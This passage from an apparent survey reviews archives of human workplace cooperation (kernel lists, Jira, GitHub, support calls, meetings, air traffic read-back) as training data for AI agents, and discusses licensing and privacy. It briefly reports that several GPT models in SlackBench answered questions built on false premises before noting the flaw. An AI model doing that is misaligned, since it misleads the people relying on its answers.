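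Open-source projects keep similar lists. *Time-Series Snapshot Network for Partner Recommendation* (2020) used email from 1999 to 2019 from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of these projects. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (2019) used 1.35 million emails from about 38,000 senders on 106 Apache lists. *The OCEAN mailing list data set* (2022) counts 954,287 messages on the Python programming language's lists from 1995 onwards. These lists contain a lot of ordinary technical discussion, but none of the three papers measures how much friction is in them. Anyone can read the standards and open-source lists, but that doesn't give them a licence to train on the messages.

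### Refusal, rudeness and silence on the kernel lists

Researchers have measured friction most closely on the mailing lists of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A developer emails a proposed code change, called a patch, and maintainers accept it, reject it or ask for a new version. For *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (2021), Ferreira, Cheng and Adams collected 406,719 emails from January 2018 to March 2019 and read 1,545 of them, all from threads about rejected patches.

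Of these emails, 89.13% were purely technical, 7.25% contained something uncivil, such as name-calling or impatience, and 3.62% had a noticeable tone that was not uncivil. One of the sentences that counted as technical is "I already have an equivalent change queued up", which in context is very likely a refusal with a reason. A collector would want thousands of sentences like it. About a tenth of the threads contained an argument, with both sides giving reasons, and even in those threads 78% of the emails were technical.

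The uncivil share is probably higher than on the list as a whole, because Ferreira and colleagues chose rejected patches from a period with several controversies. The 89% technical share is less certain than it looks, because it depends on one person's reading. A second coder checked only the emails in which the first had noticed some tone.

The list does not consistently record whether maintainers accepted a patch, so Ferreira and colleagues treated a patch as rejected if they could not match it to a change in the kernel's code. They then read 372 of the threads classified this way and found that 110 mentioned acceptance. A collector who relied on the matching alone would have mislabelled nearly 30% of that sample.

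Missing replies are also easy to misread. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the mailing list for the kernel's memory management, which received 386,535 messages between 2015 and November 2025. In its 2024 sample, 53.2% of patches got no review, but 69.7% of threads got a first reply within five hours. Both can be true because developers send patches in series, about seven to a thread in this sample, and a reviewer may reply to only one or two of them. Counting whole threads gives a better estimate of how often a developer hears nothing. By a rough count from Ferreira and colleagues' figures, 3,446 (22%) of the 15,915 apparently rejected threads that contained a patch had no reply, although some of those patches may have been accepted without comment.

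### Ubuntu's support chat

Users of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, have helped one another in public chat rooms since 2004, and the logs are in the public domain. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) contains 930,000 two-person conversations extracted from these logs, with 7.1 million messages in total. Typically a newcomer describes a problem, and a more experienced user addresses the newcomer by name and suggests a fix. Half of the conversations last six minutes or less.

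The friction consists of vague questions, fixes that fail and waiting for somebody who knows the answer. The extraction removed most of the waiting. Lowe and colleagues discarded questions that nobody answered, and their program searched for the original question only in the three minutes before the first reply. Someone who asked, waited half an hour and politely asked again would appear in the corpus without the wait, if at all. The raw logs still contain these cases. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text for training models, includes the logs up to March 2025 and stores each room's messages for one day as a single document.

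Conversations usually stop once the problem is solved, but they also stop when people give up, and the two cases look the same in the log. The helpers are volunteers who have no obligation to the newcomer and may never meet them again. An agent could learn from them how to ask for missing details, but little about how to keep a commitment over several days.

### Issue trackers and code review

An issue tracker is a program that gives each bug report or request, called an issue, its own page. Montgomery, Lüders and Maalej (2022), in *An Alternative Issue Tracking Dataset of Public Jira Repositories*, downloaded 16 public trackers that run on Jira, a widely used commercial product. The trackers cover 1,822 projects, with 2.7 million issues and 9 million comments from 2000 to January 2022. The people writing in them are developers, project staff and users who report bugs. Each issue has fields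 for who reported it, who is responsible for it, its status, any due date and how it was resolved.

Jira also logs changes to these fields, and this dataset contains 32 million such changes. The typical tracker has about twelve changes and three comments per issue. The log is useful because much cooperation happens without words, as in the filmed households. A developer who fixes a bug and closes the issue without writing anything still leaves a dated entry.

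People can also link issues, and in 11 of the 16 trackers they can mark one issue as blocking another, so a collector can search directly for work that had to wait. These blocking links may be the easiest way to find waits of several days, which the agent tests left out.

The people who fill in the fields can get them wrong. Montgomery and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a third of the issues labelled as bug reports were not bug reports. More than a third of the issues come from Apache, and only 1% concern user support, so little of the dataset shows people dealing with customers. Its CC BY 4.0 licence permits reuse with credit, but it may not cover the comments that other people wrote.

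GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, combines an issue tracker with code review. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, others comment on it, and someone with authority merges it into the project or closes it. *The Common Pile* gathered about 177 million issue and pull-request threads from 2011 onwards. Under GitHub's terms, comments inherit the licence of their project, and about 30 million of the threads came from projects with a suitable open licence. The text shows comments as first posted, without later edits, so it can include sharp remarks that their writers later softened.

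Recent pull requests may contain less human cooperation than older ones. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 90.6% of pull requests by AI agents had no review comments. Pull requests by OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.05 comments from humans, compared with 1.31 for GitHub's Copilot. A collector who wants to see how people respond to review should filter out agents' work or prefer older records.

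### From request to merge

In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai and Zhang (2026) assembled what may be the most convenient set of complete episodes. They started from syzbot, a Google service that automatically searches for kernel crashes and lists them on a public dashboard. For 6,946 fixed bugs, they linked the crash report to whatever patches, reviews and final code they could recover. In 1,099 cases, the developer posted more than one version of the patch. The most common reasons for a revision were a poor description of the change (27.4%) and a mistake in the code (25.4%), and 16.5% of first attempts fixed only part of the problem.

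This invented thread follows the course that Bai and Zhang describe. The dashboard reports that the kernel crashes when somebody unplugs a certain network adapter. Inés posts a patch that checks for missing data before using it, and the crash goes away. Pavel, who maintains the driver, declines the patch because the check only hides the fault. He explains that the driver still deletes the data while a timer is using it, and that this cause is missing from the patch description. Inés asks whether to stop the timer first or delete the data later, and Pavel answers, "Stop the timer." Four days later she posts version 2 with a note on her changes and a new test result. Pavel replies "Applied, thanks", and the dashboard links the report to the merged change.

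The coder records the friction as a refusal, Inés's responses as a question and a revision, and the ending as "done". A mailbox could contain the same messages, but the coder would have to trust that "Applied" was true and guess whether Pavel had the authority to say no. Here the merged code is public, and the kernel has an official file that lists its maintainers. The coder can also compare the two versions to see whether Inés did what Pavel asked. These checks are the main reason to prefer trackers over mailboxes, because they let somebody verify a message such as "fixed in version 2" before a model learns from it.

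Assembling an episode still takes work because developers often post a new version as a separate email instead of a reply, so the versions need matching by subject line. In 28.7% of the multi-version cases, the developer revised the patch without outside feedback, so a second version does not prove that anyone objected. Every bug in the set was eventually fixed, so it has no examples of people rightly deciding to stop. It does include long waits, with a median time to a fix of 15 days for one type of bug and 121 days for another.

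### What people settled elsewhere

All of these archives miss conversations that moved to the telephone, private messages or in-person talk. *The OCEAN mailing list data set* could match only 33% of the contributors to Python's main code repository to senders on its mailing lists. Some of the others probably used a different name or address, but many must have talked elsewhere.

This gap probably distorts the record of conflict in particular. Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 22 open-source contributors at a conference, and 14 said they would speak to a rude colleague offline. If kernel developers generally do that, the mailing list will contain the outburst but not the apology. In the same session, two sentiment-analysis programs rated an email as negative, but half of the participants thought it was civil. Its recipient, who was in the room, explained that it came from a co-worker of twenty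 years whose first language was not English.

Deletion has affected the mailboxes more than the lists. The distributors of the Enron mail removed some messages at employees' request, and staff at both companies had presumably already deleted many of their own. Short practical notes such as "got it, thanks" seem especially likely to have been deleted, though no study of these collections has measured this.

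Contributors who leave are even harder to account for. After an uncivil comment on the kernel list, the most common result was that its target stopped replying. That person may have dropped the patch, solved the problem elsewhere or left the project for good. In the thread alone, the rude message appears to have worked because no further objection follows it, and a model trained on the thread could learn that. Collectors should code such endings as "unknown" and keep them out of the good examples, even when the rude comment was technically correct.

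### Models trained and tested on these records

Developers have already trained two 7-billion-parameter models, named Comma, on *The Common Pile*, which includes some of this material. GitHub threads made up 6.06% of the main training mixture and Ubuntu chat 0.79%, after a filter for toxic language removed some documents. The final phase of training used only text chosen for its quality and included neither source. The evaluations covered knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they don't show how the models respond when someone refuses their request.

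Bai and Zhang used their histories more directly, training an adviser model to predict from a crash report the likely cause and what reviewers would object to. The adviser passed its predictions to a coding agent. On recent bugs, the agent made better repairs with the best version of the adviser than it did alone or with only a search through past cases, which Bai and Zhang describe as initial evidence. Lin and colleagues didn't train a model. They wrote a program that turned old review discussions into written rules and gave a language model the relevant ones for each new patch. It covered more of the known faults than the model alone, but 35% of its reports were false alarms. Both projects help an agent avoid objections, which is valuable but a different skill from responding well to an objection.

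Office chat would be more like an agent's working environment than any of these archives, but companies keep it private. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses staged conversations. People and AI agents carried out research projects in Slack, a workplace chat program, and linked their conversations to real code. They produced about 3,000 messages in 15 channels. Humans wrote 35.0% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35.2%. The best system scored about 80% on 140 questions about this history. Some questions had no valid answer, and several GPT models tended to answer those anyway before mentioning the false premise. The tested agents could read the workspace but not post in it, so the benchmark measures how well they understand a team's records, not how they behave in a team.

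### Choosing among the archives

GitHub and Jira are the best places to start looking for training examples, because a collector can check how each exchange ended. Ubuntu chat can add short exchanges between strangers. The two company collections are most useful as a check on the rest, since they show how colleagues write when the subject isn't code. The friction entries in the table are judgements, except where they give a figure.

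| Archive | Size | Recorded outcome | Amount of friction | Ease of lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | About 500,000 messages from about 150 people | None, except in later messages | Uncounted; probably moderate | Easy to download, but users must judge the law themselves |
| Avocado | 279 accounts | None, though attachments help | Uncounted; probably moderate | Hard: two signed agreements and no publication |
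| W3C and IETF lists | Nearly 200,000 messages in the W3C test collection alone | Partial, through successive drafts | High, mostly disagreement | Public to read; reuse needs checking |
| Apache lists | 1.35 million messages in 106 lists | Not in the messages themselves | Uncounted; probably moderate | Public to read; reuse needs checking |
| Linux kernel lists | 406,719 messages in 15 months | Only by matching patches to code, with errors | High; arguments in about 10% of threads on rejected patches | Public to read; reuse needs checking |
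| Ubuntu chat | 930,000 extracted conversations, and more in the raw logs | Rare; people just stop typing | Moderate, mostly unclear questions and failed fixes | Easy: public domain |
| Public Jira trackers | 2.7 million issues, 9 million comments | Yes, with a log of changes | High, including marked dependencies | Fairly easy: CC BY 4.0, though comments may carry other rights |
| GitHub issues and code review | About 30 million openly licensed threads | Yes, merged or closed | High in human review; little visible in agents' pull requests | Fairly easy where the project has an open licence |

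## Support transcripts, meeting records and institutional logs

A collector can often check how an exchange in a software archive ended, but nearly everyone in these archives is discussing code. Customer support transcripts, meeting records and the logs of large institutions cover other kinds of work. In some of the best-known collections the people were acting, so a collector also needs to check whether the participants were doing real work.

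### Refusals in customer support

Support work involves a lot of disagreement. For example, a customer asks for something that company policy forbids, the support worker declines, the customer insists, and sometimes the worker finds an alternative that the policy allows.

*Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes ABCD, a collection of 10,042 typed conversations built around company policy. Crowdworkers played the customers and staff of an online shop. To play staff, they had to score at least 80% on a 20-question quiz about the shop's written guidelines, and only one in five passed. Those playing customers did not know the guidelines and received a short prompt describing what they wanted, such as keeping a subscription for another year. In that example, the support worker finds the account, asks for the customer's membership level, and then refuses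 the extension because the guidelines don't allow it.

Unusually, ABCD includes the company's policy with the conversations, so a coder seldom has to enter "cannot tell" because the rules are missing. The coder can check against the policy whether the worker was right to refuse a request, and whether the worker followed the steps in order, such as verifying a customer's identity before resetting a password.

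*PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses the same guidelines to test AI models as support staff, with simulated customers who differ in how they talk and how they react to a refusal. In a pilot with one model, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy allowed some way to give the customer what they wanted. A collector should therefore record whether there was one, because good conduct includes finding it if it exists and otherwise giving the same answer however often the customer asks.

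The collector also has to choose whose behaviour to teach, since an AI agent may act as either the customer or the support worker. In Vals AI's refund test, the assistants were the customers. Real customers are poor models for that role because they may never deal with the worker again and lose little by insisting. The worker's replies are more useful, but their politeness is partly scripted and customers mostly don't return it, so an agent trained on these replies would probably apologise to colleagues far too often.

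### How staged conversations differ from real calls

*A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) warns that people hired to hold a conversation may behave differently from people having it for real. Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023), in *NatCS*, measured this difference for customer support by comparing real phone calls from five retail and financial call centres with four older staged collections and new conversations they staged themselves. Only the staged conversations are public.

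| Measure | Older staged sets | NatCS | Real calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 14–22 | 60–72 | 53–100 |
| Turns with a task label, such as asking for an account number | 53–71% | 43–45% | 28% |
| Perplexity (higher means harder for a small language model to predict) | 4.9–10.4 | 11.6–11.7 | 15.5 |
| Realism of short excerpts, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.9–3.4 (two sets) | 4.1–4.3 | 4.7 |

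Nearly three quarters of the turns in real calls have no task label. The labels cover only a few functions, so unlabelled turns are not necessarily idle. They include small talk, background detail and remarks made while somebody looks something up, and much routine cooperation probably happens in them. Part of the gap between the older sets and the real calls may come from the medium, because the older sets are mostly typed and the real calls are spoken. ABCD, which is also typed, averages 22 turns per conversation.

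Gung and colleagues made the NatCS conversations more like real calls by giving participants a list of complications to include. At least 30% of conversations had to include a pause to look something up, 5% a frustrated customer, and 5% a request the worker could not fulfil because information was missing. They estimated these percentages from ten transcripts from one call centre. A collector can therefore use NatCS to learn how people act out frustration, but not how often customers are frustrated.

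Careful staging helps with at least one task. Gung and colleagues trained programs to apply the task labels and tested them on real calls, using the same combination of precision and recall that Trinh and colleagues used for questions. A program trained on one of the older sets scored 31.6, one trained on NatCS scored 54.1, and one trained on real calls from other domains scored 59.6. NatCS therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the older set and real calls. But labelling a refusal is much easier than responding well to one, and nobody has run an equivalent test of how trained programs behave.

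### Real calls with the times removed

*CallCenterEN* (Dao, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public release of real support calls, with transcripts of 91,706 calls that average about seven minutes. Nine or ten outsourcing companies supplied the recordings, which date from around 2020. Two thirds are calls from people in the United States about Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older people. Another 8.7% are calls the companies made, often to sell something. Salespeople are expected to keep going after a "no", so a collector should leave these calls out of any examples of accepting a refusal.

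Dao and colleagues removed names, account numbers, sums of money, dates, times and durations to protect privacy. This especially damages the record of waiting. If a worker promised to call back on Thursday before noon, the transcript has placeholders for the day and hour. A coder also can't easily link the call to a later one to check whether the worker kept the promise. Waits within a call can still be measured because each word has a time stamp.

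The transcripts also lack "uh-huh" and "mhm", which Dao and colleagues treated as filler. On the telephone these sounds often mean "yes" or "go on". If a worker asks whether an address is still correct, hears "uh-huh" and moves on, the worker appears in the transcript to continue without an answer. A model could learn from such cases to proceed without confirmation.

The calls are not labelled by how they ended. Dao and colleagues suggest inferring this from the last few sentences, but that is risky because people in this job end failed calls politely too. The licence forbids commercial use, so the collection is more suitable for studying real calls than for training a product.

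Others who hold call data have released much less. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) draws on about 20,000 real calls about health insurance but publishes only 50 of them, along with 1,000 machine-generated calls. Staff at the health system that supplied the real calls reviewed the transcript of each of those 50 before publication.

### Complaints on Twitter

Companies also answer customers on Twitter, now called X, where anyone can read the exchange. *Touch Your Heart* (2018) reconstructed more than 1.5 million support conversations from 2016 and 2017. In 87.6% of them, the customer wrote once and the company replied once. *Towards Automated Customer Support* (2018) used a different collection, Customer Support on Twitter, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. The conversations it selected averaged 2.6 turns, though one had 106.

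Many public support conversations are short because the company moves the customer to a private channel. *EmoTwiCS* (2023), a study of Dutch support tweets, cites earlier research that companies do this to keep complaints out of public view. The study itself found that staff offered help offline especially after a customer had expressed anger, annoyance or disappointment. The public record is therefore most likely to end early when the customer is unhappy.

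In one thread from the dataset *twitter customer support dialogue*, a customer sarcastically asks the American phone company Sprint whether it will "magically" fix the whole family's connection. Staff ask twice for a private message, and one of them writes as a "resolution supervisor". A coder can record an escalation, but cannot tell from the thread what was wrong with the connection or whether anyone repaired it.

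*Linguistic Elements of Engaging Customer Service Discourse on Social Media* (2022) examines 500 public conversations that went beyond one round. In 85% the company was making a substantial effort to solve the problem, and 14% showed a customer's frustration or anger. These figures don't show how many problems were solved, and the paper notes that many of the conversations may have ended offline. That makes the threads poor examples of how to finish a job, though they are good examples of how to ask for missing details. A collector who wants a small set with a known licence could use TweetSumm, which *Summarizing Speech* (2025) lists as having 1,100 dialogues under an open data-sharing licence.

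### Meetings, played and real

The AMI corpus includes both real and role-played meetings. *Announcing the AMI Meeting Corpus* (Carletta, 2006) describes 100 hours of recordings, about a third of which are of meetings that groups would have held anyway. In the rest, participants play a project manager, a marketing expert and two designers who have one day to develop a new television remote control. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AMI Corpus Scenario Explained*, the players had no professional design training and received hints by email from a simulated coach.

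Carletta argues that role-play has advantages for research because the organisers can measure the quality of the team's result, they know what each player has been told, and the players don't have years of shared history that would make their behaviour hard to interpret. In Carletta's experience, players engage fully if the organisers prepare the role-play well. Because the usual objection is that players may not care about the task, the project also included real meetings as a safeguard.

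The missing history makes these recordings less useful as examples of routine cooperation. People at work put up with one another's delays partly because they will need each other next month, and a one-day project has no room for a delay of several days. The organisers also removed an ordinary source of friction, which is being given a role that doesn't suit you. When they assigned roles at random in trial runs, players disliked the ones that didn't suit them and the teams performed poorly, so at least two of the recording sites let people choose. Employees regularly get tasks they would not have chosen, and a collector might well want to see how they handle them.

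The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley recorded its own teams' meetings. ICSI describes 75 of them from 2000 to 2002, about 72 hours in all, and most were regular weekly meetings. Because the same teams met repeatedly, a coder can look for a promise in one meeting and check in a later one whether somebody kept it, although the institute held some meetings back. The meetings cover a narrow range of work. Speech and language researchers dominate them, and 29 of the 75 were meetings of the project that made the recordings.

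All the participants knew they were being recorded and could have passages deleted afterwards. They had only five and a half minutes deleted in total, more than half of it from a single meeting, and some made a running joke of saying "bleep" after a risky remark. This suggests that the talk was harmless, or that people had already held back the remarks they would have wanted deleted.

*ICSI Meeting Transcripts* (Janin, 2004) contains about 795,000 words of transcript, available under the Linguistic Data Consortium's user agreement. The University of Edinburgh's *Welcome to the ICSI Corpus* provides the transcripts and audio under CC BY 4.0, which is the easier option for a collector.

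### Councils and parliaments

City councils make real decisions in their meetings, but they do so in front of voters. *MeetingBank* (Hu, Ganter and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,366 of these meetings from six American cities and counties, with 3,579 hours of video and automatic transcripts. The meetings average 2.6 hours.

One of their examples, from Long Beach, California, contains a good piece of working talk, with an unclear request, a clarifying question, a handover and an answer. The council is about to buy insurance for injured employees. A council member wants a short report from staff but isn't sure whether the item is number 18, 19 or 20. The chair asks which one, the member settles on 18, and the chair calls up a city employee, who hands over to the city's risk manager. The risk manager explains that the price has gone up by about 6.6% because the payroll has grown, and offers to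 answer questions. The official summary records only the recommendation to buy the insurance, with its price and dates.

Minutes are a poor substitute for transcripts. *CitiLink-Minutes* (2026) contains 120 sets of official minutes from six Portuguese municipalities, with the subjects and votes labelled. It would help somebody who studies decisions, but the minutes probably leave out most of the small adjustments that led to them. MeetingBank has a similar gap in the short segments it pairs with summaries, because Hu and colleagues dropped any segment under a minute long, which probably removed some of the items that everybody agreed on at once. The full transcripts still include those items, so they are a better source for a collector.

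Parliaments publish far more text. Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues released version 5.0 of ParlaMint in 2025, with 1.2 billion words of debate from 29 European countries and regions. That is about 1,500 times as many words as the ICSI transcripts contain, so parliamentary speech would dominate a collection that sampled sources in proportion to their size. Members of opposing parties are expected to disagree in public and often speak to persuade people outside the room, which would be a tiresome way for an AI agent to handle a disagreement with a colleague.

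Editors also tidy the text. Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, is "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. Such editing is most likely to remove the passages where speakers repeat something a listener missed or correct a slip, which are a basic part of cooperation. Debates are useful mainly for their procedure, such as how a chair gives people turns and how members accept a vote they have lost.

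### Wikipedia talk pages and mission control

Wikipedia's volunteers discuss changes to each article on an attached talk page. They can alter or delete earlier comments, so *Ex Machina* (2016) concludes that no single snapshot contains every comment. *WikiConv* (2018) reconstructs the whole history from the record of edits. Its English part has about 91 million conversations, made up of 212 million actions such as adding, changing or deleting a comment.

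The changes and deletions are valuable because they can show somebody softening a sharp remark, which the GitHub threads in *The Common Pile* cannot. But conversations average only 2.3 actions, so many comments probably received no reply. Most of the friction is probably disagreement over wording or sources. The article's edit history can show whether the agreed change was made, though a coder has to match it to the discussion.

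Mission control is closer to a workplace with fixed duties. Joglekar and Hansen (2022), in *Fearless Steps Challenge Phase-1 Evaluation Plan*, report that the University of Texas at Dallas digitised 19,000 hours of audio from NASA's Apollo programme. According to *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021), about 600 specialists in different places talked over separate voice channels during Apollo 11, and the tape machines recorded 30 tracks against a common clock. Because the channels are synchronised, a listener could follow a question from a specialist's channel to the flight director's and back.

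The Apollo 11 tapes include the routine hours that most accounts of the mission leave out. *FEARLESS STEPS Challenge (FS-2)* (2020) calls the recordings a rich source of time-critical team communication. That is also their main bias, since few offices have such highly trained staff or so much at stake in a short delay. Noise and distortion also make automatic transcription unreliable, so the practical place to start is the 100-hour subset with segmented and transcribed speech. It covers five channels, including the flight director's.

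### Read-back in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers and pilots routinely check each other's understanding through a procedure called read-back. It has four steps, although most exchanges don't need all of them.

The controller first gives an instruction. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), which tests software for monitoring read-backs, the controller tells flight CCA 118 to turn right to heading 330 (a compass direction in degrees, roughly north-west) and clears it to approach runway 01.

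The pilot then repeats the instruction. Here the pilot says "turn right 30" and gives the flight number as CCA 1118, but gives the correct runway. *SCOPE* attributes the first error to mishearing. The pilot could equally have heard correctly and misspoken. The procedure works the same way in both cases because the controller doesn't need to know the cause.

The third step is correction. The example stops at the error, but a controller who noticed it might say, "CCA 118, negative, heading 330." The pilot would repeat the corrected part: "Heading 330, CCA 118."

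Finally, the controller confirms that the message has arrived, and may do so silently. If the recording has no reply after a faulty read-back, a coder may not be able to tell whether the controller missed the error or the reply wasn't recorded.

A correct read-back does not have to be word for word. In an example from *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a pilot told to turn right to heading 270 must repeat the action, the direction, the number and the aircraft's call sign, but can say "ehm" in the middle. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) accepts a read-back that omits the airline's name from the call sign but repeats the radio frequency correctly. An extra digit in the call sign, as in CCA 1118, is more serious because the call sign could then refer to another aircraft.

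Read-back makes cooperation part of a procedure. Everyone repeats every important instruction, so asking someone to repeat one doesn't imply distrust, and being corrected isn't very embarrassing. In an office, Dana might write, "So you'll send it on Wednesday, without the bank details?" and Ravi might answer, "Yes, Wednesday." An AI agent could do the same for the one or two details where a mistake would cause serious problems. It shouldn't ask for confirmation of every message, because a colleague who had to confirm them all would soon stop reading them.

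*Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), on a project that collected 5,000 hours of air traffic recordings, cites estimates that between one in a hundred and one in sixteen communications contains an error, so roughly 94 to 99 percent contain none. Errors are rare enough that one trial had six controllers produce artificial ones. Collectors should keep these staged mistakes apart from real ones, as with support calls.

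### What an event log leaves out and adds

Hospitals, IT departments and many other organisations also keep event logs, in which software adds a row each time something happens to a case. The field of process mining uses these rows to reconstruct how work actually moves through an organisation. An invented log for one IT request might look like this.

| Time | Event | Entered by |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | Request opened | Employee |
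| Monday 09:10 | Assigned to network team | Service desk |
| Monday 09:25 | Status changed to "waiting for employee" | Network team |
| Tuesday 14:30 | Status changed to "in progress" | Network team |
| Tuesday 14:50 | Reassigned to accounts team | Network team |
| Wednesday 10:05 | Resolved | Accounts team |

A coder can see from the log that the request waited 29 hours, changed hands once and was closed, but not what anyone wrote or why they acted as they did. The network team may have asked a clear question on Monday or a useless one, and it may have explained the problem to the accounts team or passed it on without explanation. Similarly, a six-hour gap between a blood test and a treatment in a hospital log could mean that the ward was overloaded or that a doctor sensibly decided to wait. An agent couldn't learn to write a good handover from records like these.

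A log is more complete than correspondence because the software adds a row whether or not anybody finds the event interesting. It includes a four-minute password reset as well as the failure that stopped the whole office. This removes much of the reporting bias, but some remains because telephone calls leave no row and busy staff may enter several steps at once at the end of a shift.

Event logs are therefore a good way to decide how many of each kind of episode to include. From a year of requests, a collector could count how many went straight through, how many were passed to someone else and how long people usually waited. These counts could replace the filmed households as the guide to how common smooth episodes are at work. The wording of the exchanges would have to come from elsewhere, ideally from messages attached to the same cases. The public Jira trackers already contain both events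 and messages, and a company could combine its own by matching its help-desk log to its email by request number.

The table lists each collection's terms and its most important distortion for training an agent. "Unverified" means a collector should confirm the licence before using the data.

| Collection | Staged or real | Terms | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | Staged | Unverified | Players follow a rule book and have nothing at stake |
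| NatCS | Staged | Public; licence unverified | Designers set the amount of friction |
| CallCenterEN | Real | CC BY-NC 4.0, no commercial use | No dates, times or "uh-huh"; mostly Medicare |
| INSURE-Dial | 50 real calls, 1,000 machine-made | MIT, a permissive licence | Very few real calls |
| Twitter support | Real | CDLA-Sharing-1.0 for TweetSumm; Kaggle set unverified | Difficult cases move to private messages |
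| AMI | About one third real | Creative Commons Attribution | One-day teams without a shared past |
| ICSI | Real | CC BY 4.0 from Edinburgh | Mostly speech and language researchers |
| MeetingBank | Real | Cities' permission for research; other uses unverified | Members also speak to voters |
| CitiLink-Minutes | Real | Unverified | Minutes omit most of the talk |
| ParlaMint | Real | CC BY 4.0 | Partisan speeches |
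| Wikipedia talk pages | Real | Share-alike for Wikipedia's text; check each dataset | Volunteers with no duty to answer |
| Fearless Steps | Real | Challenge data cleared for public release; licence unverified | Exceptional training and stakes |
| ATCO2 | Real | One-hour test set free; other terms unverified | Fixed phrases and very short exchanges |
| Hospital, IT and other event logs | Real | Different for each log; unverified | No words or reasons |

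## Permission: licences, consent and the sale of company archives

Being able to download records doesn't necessarily give a collector permission to train a model on them. Permission depends on who wrote the records, who owns them, what terms they were collected under, whom they describe and where those people live. Checking in this order makes sense because problems with authorship or terms are usually quicker to find than problems with privacy.

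The supplier-file thread shows why a collector needs all five checks. Dana and Ravi wrote the messages as part of their jobs, so their employer probably owns them. The company may have kept the messages under a policy that mentions only security and record-keeping. The thread describes Dana, Ravi and Helen, and the file describes suppliers who know nothing about it. If Ravi works in Dublin, European law protects him even if everyone else works in Ohio.

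### Who wrote the messages and who owns them

Under US copyright law, an employer counts as the author of whatever its employees write as part of their work. As far as copyright goes, Dana and Ravi's employer could therefore license their messages without asking them. Copyright doesn't protect very short phrases, so it probably doesn't cover a message like "Wednesday is fine" at all.

But a company mailbox also holds messages from customers, suppliers and freelancers. The company owns the copies it received, but the senders or their employers keep the copyright. A freelancer usually keeps the copyright in a report unless a contract transfers it. A company that sells its whole mailbox is therefore selling copies of many messages it has no right to license. It may also have promised customers confidentiality, and that promise applies whoever owns the copyright.

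Public archives, by contrast, have too many owners. Each person who posts to a mailing list or comments on a bug report normally keeps the copyright, unless their employer holds it. The organisation that runs the archive can license the posts and comments only if its terms of use gave it that right.

### Open licences, research agreements and no licence at all

An open licence lets anyone copy a work on stated conditions. CC BY requires credit, and share-alike licences also require people to release adaptations under the same licence. Courts have not settled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. A careful collector would publish a list of sources with the model and store share-alike text separately, so that it can be removed if courts decide that a model is an adaptation.

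CC BY 4.0 does not license privacy or publicity rights. Even when a set of meeting transcripts is free to copy under this licence, the people who spoke in the meetings can still have grounds to object.

A research-only agreement, like the one that comes with the Avocado mail collection, is a contract that binds whoever signs it, even where copyright law would have allowed the use. These agreements cause the most trouble when a project changes hands, such as when a university trains a model and a company later wants to sell it. A collector should ask the distributor in writing whether a trained model counts as derived work. The time to ask is before training, because nobody can reliably remove one collection from a finished model.

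Text without a licence is the most common kind, and copyright applies to it automatically. In the European Union, anyone with lawful access may copy text for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that use. In the United States, a collector without permission has to rely on fair use.

### Fair use after the ROSS ruling

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market.

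On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The Rio Times, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), reports that the court found no fair use but distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The ruling binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. In June 2025, two judges in California had found that AI companies' training on books was fair use, though one warned that such copying will often be illegal. Lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

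No court has ruled on training an agent on office correspondence, so a collector has to reason from these cases. Someone who trains a support agent on a firm's support transcripts and sells it to that firm's customers is in much the same position as ROSS. Fair use should be easier to argue for a general assistant trained on twenty-year-old scheduling emails, because it doesn't compete with the people who wrote them.

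The trade in company archives could weaken that argument. If companies can sell their old messages for training, copying the messages for free deprives them of a sale. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted harm to a potential market for training data against ROSS, while both California judges refused to count lost training fees. Which view prevails will matter more for office email than for most text, because office email had almost no market value before AI developers wanted it.

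How the collector obtained the copy matters too. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, although the judge in that case had found the training itself to be fair use. A collector should avoid hacked or leaked mailboxes, however useful their contents.

### Why owning a message doesn't settle privacy

Suppose a flight attendant writes to a colleague, "I'm at the hospital with my daughter, could you take my Thursday shift?" The message is a good example of a handover, but it also reveals that the attendant's daughter was at the hospital. The airline probably owns it. Copyright law gives neither the attendant nor the daughter any say in how it is used, so any protection has to come from privacy law, a contract or the restraint of whoever holds the archive.

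Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, lawyers at the American campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), set out the general objection in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (2026). They point out that work messages can show people organising for better pay, discussing a disability or talking about religion and family. Employees shared these things to do their jobs or get on with colleagues, and when they were hired they could not have expected anyone to train AI on them.

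The law in most of the United States does little about this. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji write that many American privacy laws treat data as property and that most exclude workers. California is an exception, because its consumer privacy law has covered employees since 2023. Elsewhere, protection may depend on a union contract or a promise in the employer's staff handbook.

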